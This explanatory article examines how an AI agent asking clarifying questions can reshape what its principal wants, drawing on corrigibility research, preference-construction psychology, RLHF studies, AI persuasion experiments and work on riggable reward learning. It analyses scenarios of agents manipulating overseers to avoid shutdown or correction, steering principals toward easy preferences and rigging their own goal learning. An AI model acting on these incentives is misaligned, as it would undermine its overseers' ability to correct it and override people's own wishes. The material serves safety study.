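# How an agent can ask what its principals want without changing what they want

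## Why asking for clarification can change what a person wants

Many instructions have more than one reasonable reading, and an agent can ask a clarifying question to find out which one the speaker meant. The question also gives the speaker something to think about, and people sometimes form or drop a wish while answering. An agent can therefore change the wishes it is trying to serve, even though asking seems safe because it leaves the decision with the speaker. In AI safety, this problem is part of the study of corrigibility, which is about how to build agents that people can correct.

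Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a set of short stories in 2024 about an agent called Cora and the man she serves, Prince. In one of them, Prince tells her to "make the house look nice". Cora has a guess about what he means, but she can think of many other possibilities and does not trust herself to infer someone's taste, so she asks. She learns that he wants the house tidy and clean. She keeps asking about details until more questions would break an earlier instruction not to pester him. Then she starts cleaning, beginning with changes he can undo and quietly narrating her reasoning. Harms does not give the wording of her questions, although the wording matters a great deal.

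Prince is the principal, the person or group whose instructions the agent follows and who may correct it. Cora is a corrigible agent: she helps her principal to understand, correct, redirect or stop her, and does not resist when he does. A preference ranks one way things could be above another, such as a bare hall above a cluttered one. A reward function puts numbers on such rankings by scoring outcomes, or whole courses of events, on how well they meet a particular person's or agent's goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, so Cora's policy covers both her opening question and what she does if Prince shrugs. Preference influence is any change, good or bad, that the agent's behaviour causes in what the principal wants. Manipulation is illegitimate preference influence, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

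### Where Cora can steer

Cora's choice of question steers Prince's attention. "Which rooms feel cluttered?" makes him look for clutter, while "Which walls are you tired of?" makes him look at the paint, and he may well become tired of walls he hadn't thought about before. Both questions fit the instruction, and Cora could ask either in good faith.

She can also steer Prince by how she presents the options. Suppose she offers him tidying, repainting or new furniture. He is less likely to bring up the garden because it isn't on the list. The price of the furniture makes repainting look modest. If she calls tidying "the usual", he can choose it without effort. In many psychology experiments, wording, order and defaults like these have changed people's answers.

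Eventually Cora has to propose an interpretation of what Prince wants or start acting on one. If she asks, "I take it you want the place tidied, shall I begin?", Prince needs a reason to object. If she simply begins, the house changes around him while he is still making up his mind. A freshly painted hall makes the kitchen next door look shabby, and he may end up wanting a new kitchen he would never otherwise have thought about. Reversible work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Harms's story, Cora puts rubbish in a bin instead of burning it, so she can return a crumpled sheet from the desk that turns out to be Prince's notes, but she can't undo the effect on him of seeing his desk clear.

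### Revealing, informing and changing

A question can have three different effects on the person who answers it. It can reveal a preference the person already held, which changes only what the asker knows. For example, Prince has disliked the clutter in the hall for months, and he says so when Cora asks.

A clarifying question can change what a person wants by giving him new information. Suppose Prince's reward function gives 5 to a tidied house, 8 to a well-painted one and 0 to a badly painted one, and he believes that paint jobs go well nine times in ten. Painting then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so he prefers it to tidying. Cora asks whether he still wants paint given the damp in the walls, which cuts the chance of a good result to one in two. The expected reward of painting falls to 0.5 × 8 = 4, and he asks her to tidy instead. He now wants a different job done, but his reward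 function has not changed.

A question can also create or change a preference. Cora asks Prince whether he would like the house to feel warm or calm. He has never thought about it, finds that "calm" appeals to him, and from then on judges every room by whether it feels calm. This is a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering.

The distinction fits in one line of standard decision theory. The value Prince places on a job *a* is

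V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · R(o),

the sum over possible outcomes *o* of how likely he thinks each outcome is if Cora does *a*, times how much he would like it. A question that merely reveals leaves both P and R alone and improves Cora's estimate of R. Informing him alters P. Creating or changing a preference alters R, or fills in an entry that was blank. Whether informing counts as preference influence then depends on which ranking one has in mind, since Prince's ranking of jobs has changed and his ranking of finished houses has not.

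Real conversations are messier, because one question can do all of these things at once. They can look identical to Cora, since in each case she hears "tidy, please". To tell them apart, she would need to know what Prince would have said if she had asked a different question or none at all, and she can't find that out once she has asked the first one.

Requiring Cora to be honest does not stop her questions from changing what a person wants either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a corrigible agent with five separate scoring terms, one of which gives +1 if every message the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise. Cora could mention the damp, leave out the cheap treatment for it, and still score +1. A bare question such as "which walls are you tired of?" asserts nothing, so the term has nothing to check. Nayebi designed the term for the narrower purpose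 of removing the agent's incentive to talk people into pressing its off switch for false reasons.

### An agent with nothing else to go on

A human decorator who gets a vague answer can fall back on her taste and the standards of her trade. If a client seems to have come to want purple ceilings because of something she said, she may judge that something has gone wrong. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an agent that lacks this fallback by design. Its single overriding objective is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. It has no view of its own about what makes a house nice, and it is supposed to stop and seek guidance when a decision is ambiguous or irreversible.

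Potham and Harms give the example of a principal who asks for maximum company profits. The agent asks what timeframe to use, what constraints to place on its methods, and whether to flag harm to outsiders. It adds that the principal will be able to change or halt the objective at any time. Potham and Harms present this as deference, and it is deferential compared with going ahead without asking. But the questions still influence the principal somewhat. A principal who had not been thinking about outsiders now is, and probably finds it awkward to answer "no, don't tell me". Many people would call that a good influence, but it is still one the agent chose to exert.

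For such an agent, the answer defines the whole task. Prince corrects Cora by telling her what he wants, and she acts on what he says. If Cora's questions have shaped what he wants, his answer repeats her own guess with his authority behind it, and she has no independent standard that would show her the mistake. Steering his answer therefore defeats the correction that she exists to allow, even if she carries out every instruction and looks perfectly obedient throughout.

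A purely corrigible agent has no favourite house, which gives it less reason to steer than an agent with designs of its own, but it does have leanings. Harms's Cora likes actions that are familiar, easy to undo and light on resources, because these keep Prince in a position to correct her. Tidying is all three, and it is much easier to be corrigible to a Prince who wants tidying than to one who wants a wall knocked down. Nothing in the story suggests that she pressured him, but the answer she got was about the mildest reading available, and an agent with her habits might drift towards questions that tend to produce such answers without planning to. Only testing could show whether a trained system would do this. Potham and Harms propose training runs and tests but report no results, so the stories describe intended behaviour and are not evidence about any actual machine.

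### The 2015 requirement

The requirement that an agent not interfere with the minds of the people who correct it is as old as the technical use of the word "corrigible". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

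The ban on manipulation needs stating because most goals give an agent a reason to manipulate. For example, an agent that maximizes a utility function U might learn that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. If they find out, they will change it, and a future in which the agent pursues U\* scores badly according to U. So the agent has a reason to keep them from finding out, or to persuade them that they wanted U all along.

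Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which programmers may press a shutdown button, in effect answering the question "shall I carry on?" The agent gets one score if it carries on and another if they press and it shuts down. To use made-up numbers, suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown is worth *c*, and the programmers press half the time. Leaving them alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, or 5 + 0.5*c*. Now suppose the agent can give up 1 point of its work to persuade them not to press, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%. That is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, or 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better whenever *c* is below 7.75. If the agent could instead give up 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 90%, for instance by frightening them, it would gain by doing so whenever *c* is above 10.25. Between those two figures it leaves the programmers alone. The less work it must give up to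 influence them, the narrower this band gets, until only *c* = 10 is safe. An agent that prefers one answer strongly enough will therefore give up some of its work to make that answer more likely. Soares and colleagues tried adding a correction that keeps the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent as circumstances change, but found that it created perverse incentives of its own, and left the problem open.

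They argue against the natural fix, which is to add a penalty for manipulation. The agent would still want the programmers to believe something convenient, so it would search for ways to produce that belief that the penalty doesn't define as deception. They consider running such a search a design error, even if it is expected to find nothing. They want an agent that has no incentive to manipulate in the first place. The argument seems strong against an agent that has its own goal and is only restricted in how it pursues it. It has less force against Cora, who is supposed to have no rival goal, though her lean towards easy answers suggests that the argument still applies to her to some extent.

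The original requirement was mainly about the agent itself. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, words it as a ban on manipulating or deceiving operators, especially about properties of the agent that might lead them to modify it. Prince's house differs because Cora is hiding no defect and he is not trying to repair her. But *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the narrower framing a mistake. Its writers, who also worked on the 2015 paper, wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The button mattered to them as one more bit of information about what people want, which the agent should take in without interfering. The supplement also lists, as a failure, an agent that manipulates people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. Cora would be doing this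 on a small scale if she talked Prince into tidying.

### Prince's Friday nights

Harms, who has also tried to formalize corrigibility, uses a story to show how he wants an agent to behave. Prince, the principal, likes to get drunk on Fridays. Cora, his agent, thinks this is bad because he is less able to correct her while drunk, and in the long run he is more likely to fall ill or die. She sees three options: ignore the habit; suggest that he stop, and offer him a drug she has discovered that would take away his desire for alcohol; or slip him the drug, and afterwards either tell him or keep it secret.

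She knows Prince well enough to expect that nothing will change whether she ignores the habit or makes the suggestion. She also suspects that if she drugs him, he will later think the change was for the better, whether or not he learns of it. The option tempts her because its immediate effect would be to give him more control over her, which is all she wants. She rejects it because such actions often have nasty further consequences, and this one might shift power from him to her. Instead, she makes the suggestion at a suitable moment and explains her thinking. Prince turns her down, as she predicted, and suggests that she be even more wary of changing his values without his consent.

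Cora gives no weight to the approval that Prince would have expressed afterwards. An agent that counted such approval could justify almost any change to a person, as long as the change also made the person glad of it. She does accept some influence, since her suggestion is an attempt to change what Prince does and, if he accepts the drug, what he wants. But Prince can recognize the attempt and refuse it, which he does.

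But this case is easier than the house. Drugging someone is clearly off limits, while no clear line separates "which rooms feel cluttered?" from "which walls are you tired of?" Harms also makes Cora's choice easy by having her expect the suggestion to fail. If she had known that Prince would refuse one phrasing and accept another, equally honest one, she would have had to choose between them, and "make a suggestion and explain" would not have been enough to decide which to use.

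## How wording, order and defaults shape answers

Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people who answer a question usually report preferences they already hold or construct them on the spot. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 research review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire best describes how people choose jobs, homes, medical treatments and other things that are important, complicated or unfamiliar. They have no list of preferences to consult, so they construct an answer, for instance by adjusting a starting number or choosing based on the feature that seems most important. A 2006 collection of the same name, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that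 people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

The standard theory of rational choice assumes that a person ranks two options the same way however someone describes them (description invariance) and however someone asks about them (procedure invariance). Researchers use "frame" to mean a feature of presentation, such as wording, order or a default, that leaves the options unchanged. If frames change people's rankings, no single utility function can describe what they want.

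Some economists think that people do have stable preferences and that experiments measure them badly. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice, and *Preference Discovery* builds this idea into ordinary microeconomics. On this account, a person's early choices look inconsistent because he is still learning what he likes, and his later choices are more consistent. In several market experiments, the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up shrank with repetition. Timothy Cason and Plott also suggested that some odd results come from people misunderstanding the experiment. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) found the same gap even among people who had shown that they understood the task. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that people often construct preferences,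 but that many real-world preferences are stable and laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people construct them.

The two views have similar implications for Cora. Prince will choose a colour for his hall only a few times in his life, so even if he has a stable taste, she will be asking before he has discovered it.

### Gains, losses and prices

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the best-known framing experiment. Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described by deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the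 gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

This effect has held up, although it is usually smaller. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 reports found an average framing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The Many Labs project, which repeated the disease problem in 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people, found an effect of about 0.6, roughly half the original. David Mandel argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", so the two wordings describe different options, and he found no framing effect when he wrote "exactly 200". Uri Simonsohn later found one even with "exactly". If Mandel is right about some readers, the wording changes what they believe, which the last section called P, but not R. In any case, Tversky and Kahneman asked each student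 only once, so their experiment shows a difference in answers but can't establish a lasting change in how anyone valued lives.

The way of answering matters as well as the wording. Slovic describes a study that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

- a safe bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
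- a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth nine chips on average. The gamblers chose them about equally often, but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

Suppose someone prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but values the safe bet at $2 and the long shot at $4. He can lose money without playing either bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $4, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for $2. He is now $2 poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this to some of their participants.

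The economists David Grether and Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the studies and controlled for them, but the reversals remained. Slovic reports that later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which gives some support to Plott's view.

People sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on another, seemingly because they set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little. In an experiment that Slovic ran with Tversky and Kahneman, overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of these reversals. The reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to translate into money. Similarly, when people chose directly between two road-safety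 programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have picked that programme.

In the casino, the same person gave both rankings within one session, so it makes little sense to say that one replaced the other. The experiment gives no reason to call either ranking the real one. Cora could get conflicting rankings from Prince in the same way, by asking which of two jobs he would rather have and later asking what each is worth to him.

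### Arbitrary numbers and ready-made answers

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an obviously irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for goods. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then state the most they would pay for it. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet each student's offers made sense relative to one another, and nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines.

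Ariely and his co-authors called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", and it is hard to reconcile with the discovery view. An arbitrary number had shifted the whole set of choices while leaving them orderly, so orderly choices don't necessarily reveal an underlying preference. In further experiments, the researchers paid people to listen to unpleasant noises, and the first price a person considered still influenced the prices he asked for later in the session. They didn't test whether this influence lasted for weeks.

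Other economists have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring in 2012, and in 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides still found a moderate effect on average. So a price that Cora happens to mention may well move Prince's budget towards it, but probably by less than the keyboard figures suggest.

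A default can change people's answers without suggesting a number. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% signed up. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed on the list, and when there was no default and they had to choose, 79% said yes. The first result was far below the other two, so anyone who had used only that form would have badly underestimated support for donation.

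A default can have effects for years just because nobody revisits the form, without any lasting change in what people want. The donor experiment asked a hypothetical question once, so it can't distinguish this from a lasting change in preferences.

Defaults are one type of nudge, a change in presentation meant to alter behaviour without banning options or changing their prices much. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues averaged 58 default studies in 2019 and found a large effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in general in 2022 and found an effect of 0.43. But journals prefer to publish successes, which inflates averages of published results. Mertens and colleagues had calculated that their figure could fall to 0.08 if this bias was severe. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and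 colleagues corrected for the bias with a different method, got 0.04, and concluded that there was no remaining evidence that nudges work on average. They called the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided part of the problem by obtaining every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or not. Those 126 trials raised take-up of whatever the unit was promoting by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Hardly any of the units' trials changed a default, so the comparison is mostly informative about reminders and reworded letters. An average over such different interventions is a poor guide to any one of them. The evidence for defaults looks stronger than the evidence for nudging in general, and it would be a mistake to assume that every small change of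 wording affects what people do.

### Earlier questions and the question itself

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, 73% said yes. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the test in 1980 and got 55% and 75%. The Many Labs project also found the effect, using an updated version of the questions.

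People who have just demanded access for their own reporters find it hard to refuse the same access to the other side's. They probably already believed in fair dealing, and the earlier question made that belief relevant. None of these surveys included a follow-up to test whether respondents had become friendlier to foreign reporters, so again the evidence shows only an effect on answers. If Cora asks Prince what his guests complain about before she asks what he wants done, she is likely to hear more about guests than if she asked in the reverse order.

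The order of information can matter too. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* gave people search results that favoured one side of a question. In an experiment on whether people are born gay or choose to be, the number holding the favoured view rose 17.8%, from 135 before the search to 159 straight after it.

Asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. In 1993 Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein published a study of more than 40,000 American households, some of which had answered a survey question about whether they intended to buy a car. Over the next six months, 3.3% of the households that had answered bought one, compared with 2.4% of the others. Repeated questioning made people with no plans to buy even less likely to do so, which suggests that the question pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning.

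This "mere-measurement" effect lasted for months and showed up in real purchases, so asking changed more than people's answers. But the question may have only reminded people of something they already half intended, or made a vague plan specific, without creating a new want. Later results are mixed. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations across 116 tests, while a 2015 review of trials on health behaviour by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found 0.09, with signs of publication bias. In an early experiment by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues, asking people whether they expected to vote raised turnout by about 25 percentage points. When Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated it with a much larger sample in 2003, they found no effect.

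### Choices people never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how well people know their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly switched the pictures, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once on about 13% of these trials, and detection was at most 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Many people gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had turned down.

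The 2005 experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but not that they come to want it. In a follow-up that Johansson, Hall and others published in 2014, people who saw the same pairs again were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but had been led to think they preferred. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues did something similar in 2018 with answers to a political questionnaire. Some of the resulting shifts in attitude were still present a week later, and they were larger among people who had argued for the altered answer. Of the laboratory effects described so far, this one provides the best evidence of a lasting change in what people say they favour.

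It depended on deception, which an honest agent would rule out, but Cora could produce a mild version of it by mistake. If she mishears Prince, tells him "you wanted the walls done first" and asks why, he may well give a reason.

Ordinary decisions also change preferences, but perhaps not for long. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute. The students then chose between two invented job offers, one with a shorter commute and a private office, the other with better pay and more holiday. Around the time they chose, they rated the good points of the job they were choosing as better and its bad points as less bad. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to their starting levels, and in another experiment with 82 students they did so within 15 minutes.

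Simon and colleagues conclude that people form preferences to make a decision and then drop them. One of their measures fits this less well. Students rated the importance of job features on a scale from 0 to 8. For features on which their chosen job was worse, the rating fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and a week later it was still only 4.75. The jobs were also imaginary, and before the final ratings the students read that both companies had moved out of state, so nobody had to live with the choice. Prince, by contrast, would pass his newly painted walls every morning and have many chances to remember why he had wanted them.

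In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on what happens after a choice and report that choosing changes preferences most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Some brain-imaging studies also suggest that hard choices leave lasting traces. An agent that has reason to ask about a preference is likely to find a weak or uncertain one. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference intervenes in how it forms.

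### Fitting people to the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) make use of a question's influence, which the experiments so far treat as a nuisance or a curiosity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of things a system has done, and an algorithm infers from their answers a reward function for the system to pursue. The algorithm has to assume a preference model, a formula for how someone with a given reward function would answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer as a chosen formula predicts, instead of looking for a formula that fits how people already answer, as researchers usually do.

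Their participants watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. An ordinary move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short routes. One preference model scores a route by its partial return, the sum of the points collected along it:

partial return = Σ rₜ

Another scores it by regret, which measures how far each move falls short of the best one available:

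regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V\*(s) is the most the vehicle can still earn from square *s*, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can still earn if it makes move *a* there. With either score, the chance that someone prefers route 1 to route 2 is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is route 1's score minus route 2's.

The two models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose the destination is six moves away and the only coins lie in the opposite direction. Route A makes three moves away from the destination and collects three coins, for a partial return of 0. Route B makes three moves towards it and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. The partial return model gives a 95% chance that people prefer A. The regret model compares each route with the best possible total from the start, which is 50 − 6 = 44. Route B can still reach that total, so its regret is 0, while route A leaves nine moves to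 go and can reach only 41, so its regret is 3. The regret model therefore gives a 95% chance that people prefer B. If people pick B, an algorithm that assumes partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments, each with a control group. In the first, they showed people each route's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these scores and judge routes by it. In the third, they gave the same training, then moved people to a different game with a spaceship and new rewards. In the fourth, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

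The fifth experiment also varied only the question, but its setup included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. A sensible move could therefore turn out badly, and regret no longer matched a third score, the change in expected return. This score adds the points earned along a route to the difference between the vehicle's prospects at the end and at the start. To encourage people to judge by it, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

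| What changed | Target model | People (changed/control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Reward function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
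| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No real difference | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Unclear | Mixed |

The last column shows how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving under the true rules. In the tunnel experiment, the question meant to bring people's answers closer to change in expected return had the side effect of bringing them significantly closer to regret.

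These numbers support the claim that training and on-screen scores change people's answers, but they are weaker evidence that wording alone does. The groups in the experiments after the first were very small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, about fifty per person, so one unusual participant could strongly affect the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks: 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. The results therefore describe people who understood the game well, and even among them the question had only a small effect.

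Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard these interventions as better measurement rather than steering. They fixed the reward function by teaching everyone the same points, so the interventions could change only how people turned those points into answers. The driving results support this view, because in most cases the altered answers helped the algorithm recover the true rules. They also point out that no question shows exactly what people want. Annotators disagree about what an instruction such as "helpful" means, and some change their answers when they know a system will learn from them. On this view, designing a feedback screen is a form of survey design and needs the same care.

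A critic could object that the argument depends on knowing the reward function in advance. Nobody has taught Prince how many points a tidy hall is worth, so if Cora asks him which room reflects better decisions, she can't tell whether she has helped him express his taste or given him a new standard to judge by. The tunnel result shows that even researchers who know the true rewards can influence people in ways the researchers didn't intend. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that designers might want people to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithm more efficient, which benefits the designer but may not benefit the person answering. Their evidence is good for tasks with a known score. Extending it to matters of taste requires an assumption they didn't test, that a reward function underlies people's answers and stays the same when the question changes.

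### Writing and talking with AI

Experiments with AI assistants test similar influences on real opinions. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early one by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant were twice as likely to write something that agreed with it, and their answers in a later survey shifted the same way.

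*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger test that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. Those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

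In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before the writing task. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions didn't change. Most users thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Telling them about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term, so they can't say whether the change lasted.

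Warnings may work better when the persuasion is overt. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped protect people when they received it before talking with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Perhaps people can argue back when they know that someone is arguing with them, whereas an autocomplete suggestion hardly looks like an argument. Neither experiment compared the two situations directly.

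The side a chatbot takes in a discussion can affect whether people change their opinions, but people also change them when it takes no side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave a balanced view. Of those who talked to the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinions, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The experiment had no group that thought about the topic alone, so some of the people who changed their opinions after a balanced conversation might have done so without it.

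Most of these researchers decided in advance which way to influence people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instructed four commercial models to persuade people about immigration or the minimum wage, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) assigned its chatbot a party and a position. Cora has no such instructions. The experiments show how far an assistant can shift someone's views when it has a side to argue, but they give only indirect evidence about an assistant that is trying to find out what the person thinks.

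*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that such changes can last. In its three studies, nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model, typically for seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation with GPT-4o shifted agreement by 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, a 41% advantage, which implies shifts of about ten and seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained, whereas the job ratings in Simon and colleagues' study returned to normal within minutes. One likely reason is that the chatbots gave people facts and arguments they could remember and reuse, while the students rating jobs had only adjusted their existing views to make one choice easier.

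## When an agent can rig what it learns about its goal

Researchers gave most of those assistants a side, but an agent can also acquire a reason to push people without being given one. If it learns its goal from people's answers and then tries to achieve that goal as fully as possible, it does better when their answers give it an easy goal. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied agents that manipulate the selection of their own values in this way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave exact conditions under which an agent can do it. "Online" means that the agent keeps learning its goal while acting on it. More often, researchers finish learning a reward function before they train an agent to pursue it. Cora has to do both at once because she asks Prince questions in the middle of the job.

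### From a record of events to a goal

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that takes an action, observes what happens, acts again, and continues for a fixed number of turns. The complete record of its actions and observations is a history, *h*. In the house, *h* would contain every question Cora asks and every reply she gets. A reward function *R* gives each complete history a number. A reward-learning process is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for reward functions:

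P(R | h)

This is the probability that *R* is the right reward function to serve, given that *h* is what happened.

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers both an agent that asks its owner and believes the reply and one that writes down whichever goal is easiest and treats the note as its instructions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, explains why. Facts about the world don't determine what anyone prefers without a rule for inferring preferences from them, and many rules that sound like learning let the agent choose the result.

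The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · [ Σ P(R | h) · R(h) ]

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. Each history gets its score from the reward functions that the agent would believe in at the end of that history. So the agent can raise V either by scoring well on a given reward function or by arranging to end up believing in one that gives higher rewards. Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, described the danger as an incentive to "update in a particular direction".

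To remove that incentive, the agent's goal would have to depend on something its actions can't touch. Armstrong and colleagues use the environment, μ, which fixes how likely each observation is after any sequence of actions. It includes what every person would say in reply to every question. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a prior, a probability for each one, and updates these as it observes. A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if it has the form

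P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The factor P(R | μ) settles which reward function is right in each possible world. The factor P(μ | h) is how likely that world is, given what the agent has seen. Nothing the agent does changes P(R | μ). Its actions affect only how much it finds out, so learning its goal is like learning the height of a mountain.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition. Reward functions are lists of scores, so one can average them. After history *h*, the agent's average reward function is

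e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R

and the process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. In words, the agent has no plan that it can expect to move its average goal in a chosen direction. If it has such a plan, the process is riggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a coin that someone has already tossed, where heads means one goal and tails another. Before looking, the agent gives each goal an even chance. Looking will make it certain of its goal, but the average over the two possible results is still half and half, the same as if it hadn't looked, so looking rigs nothing. If the agent instead picks up the coin and lays it down heads up, it changes that average.

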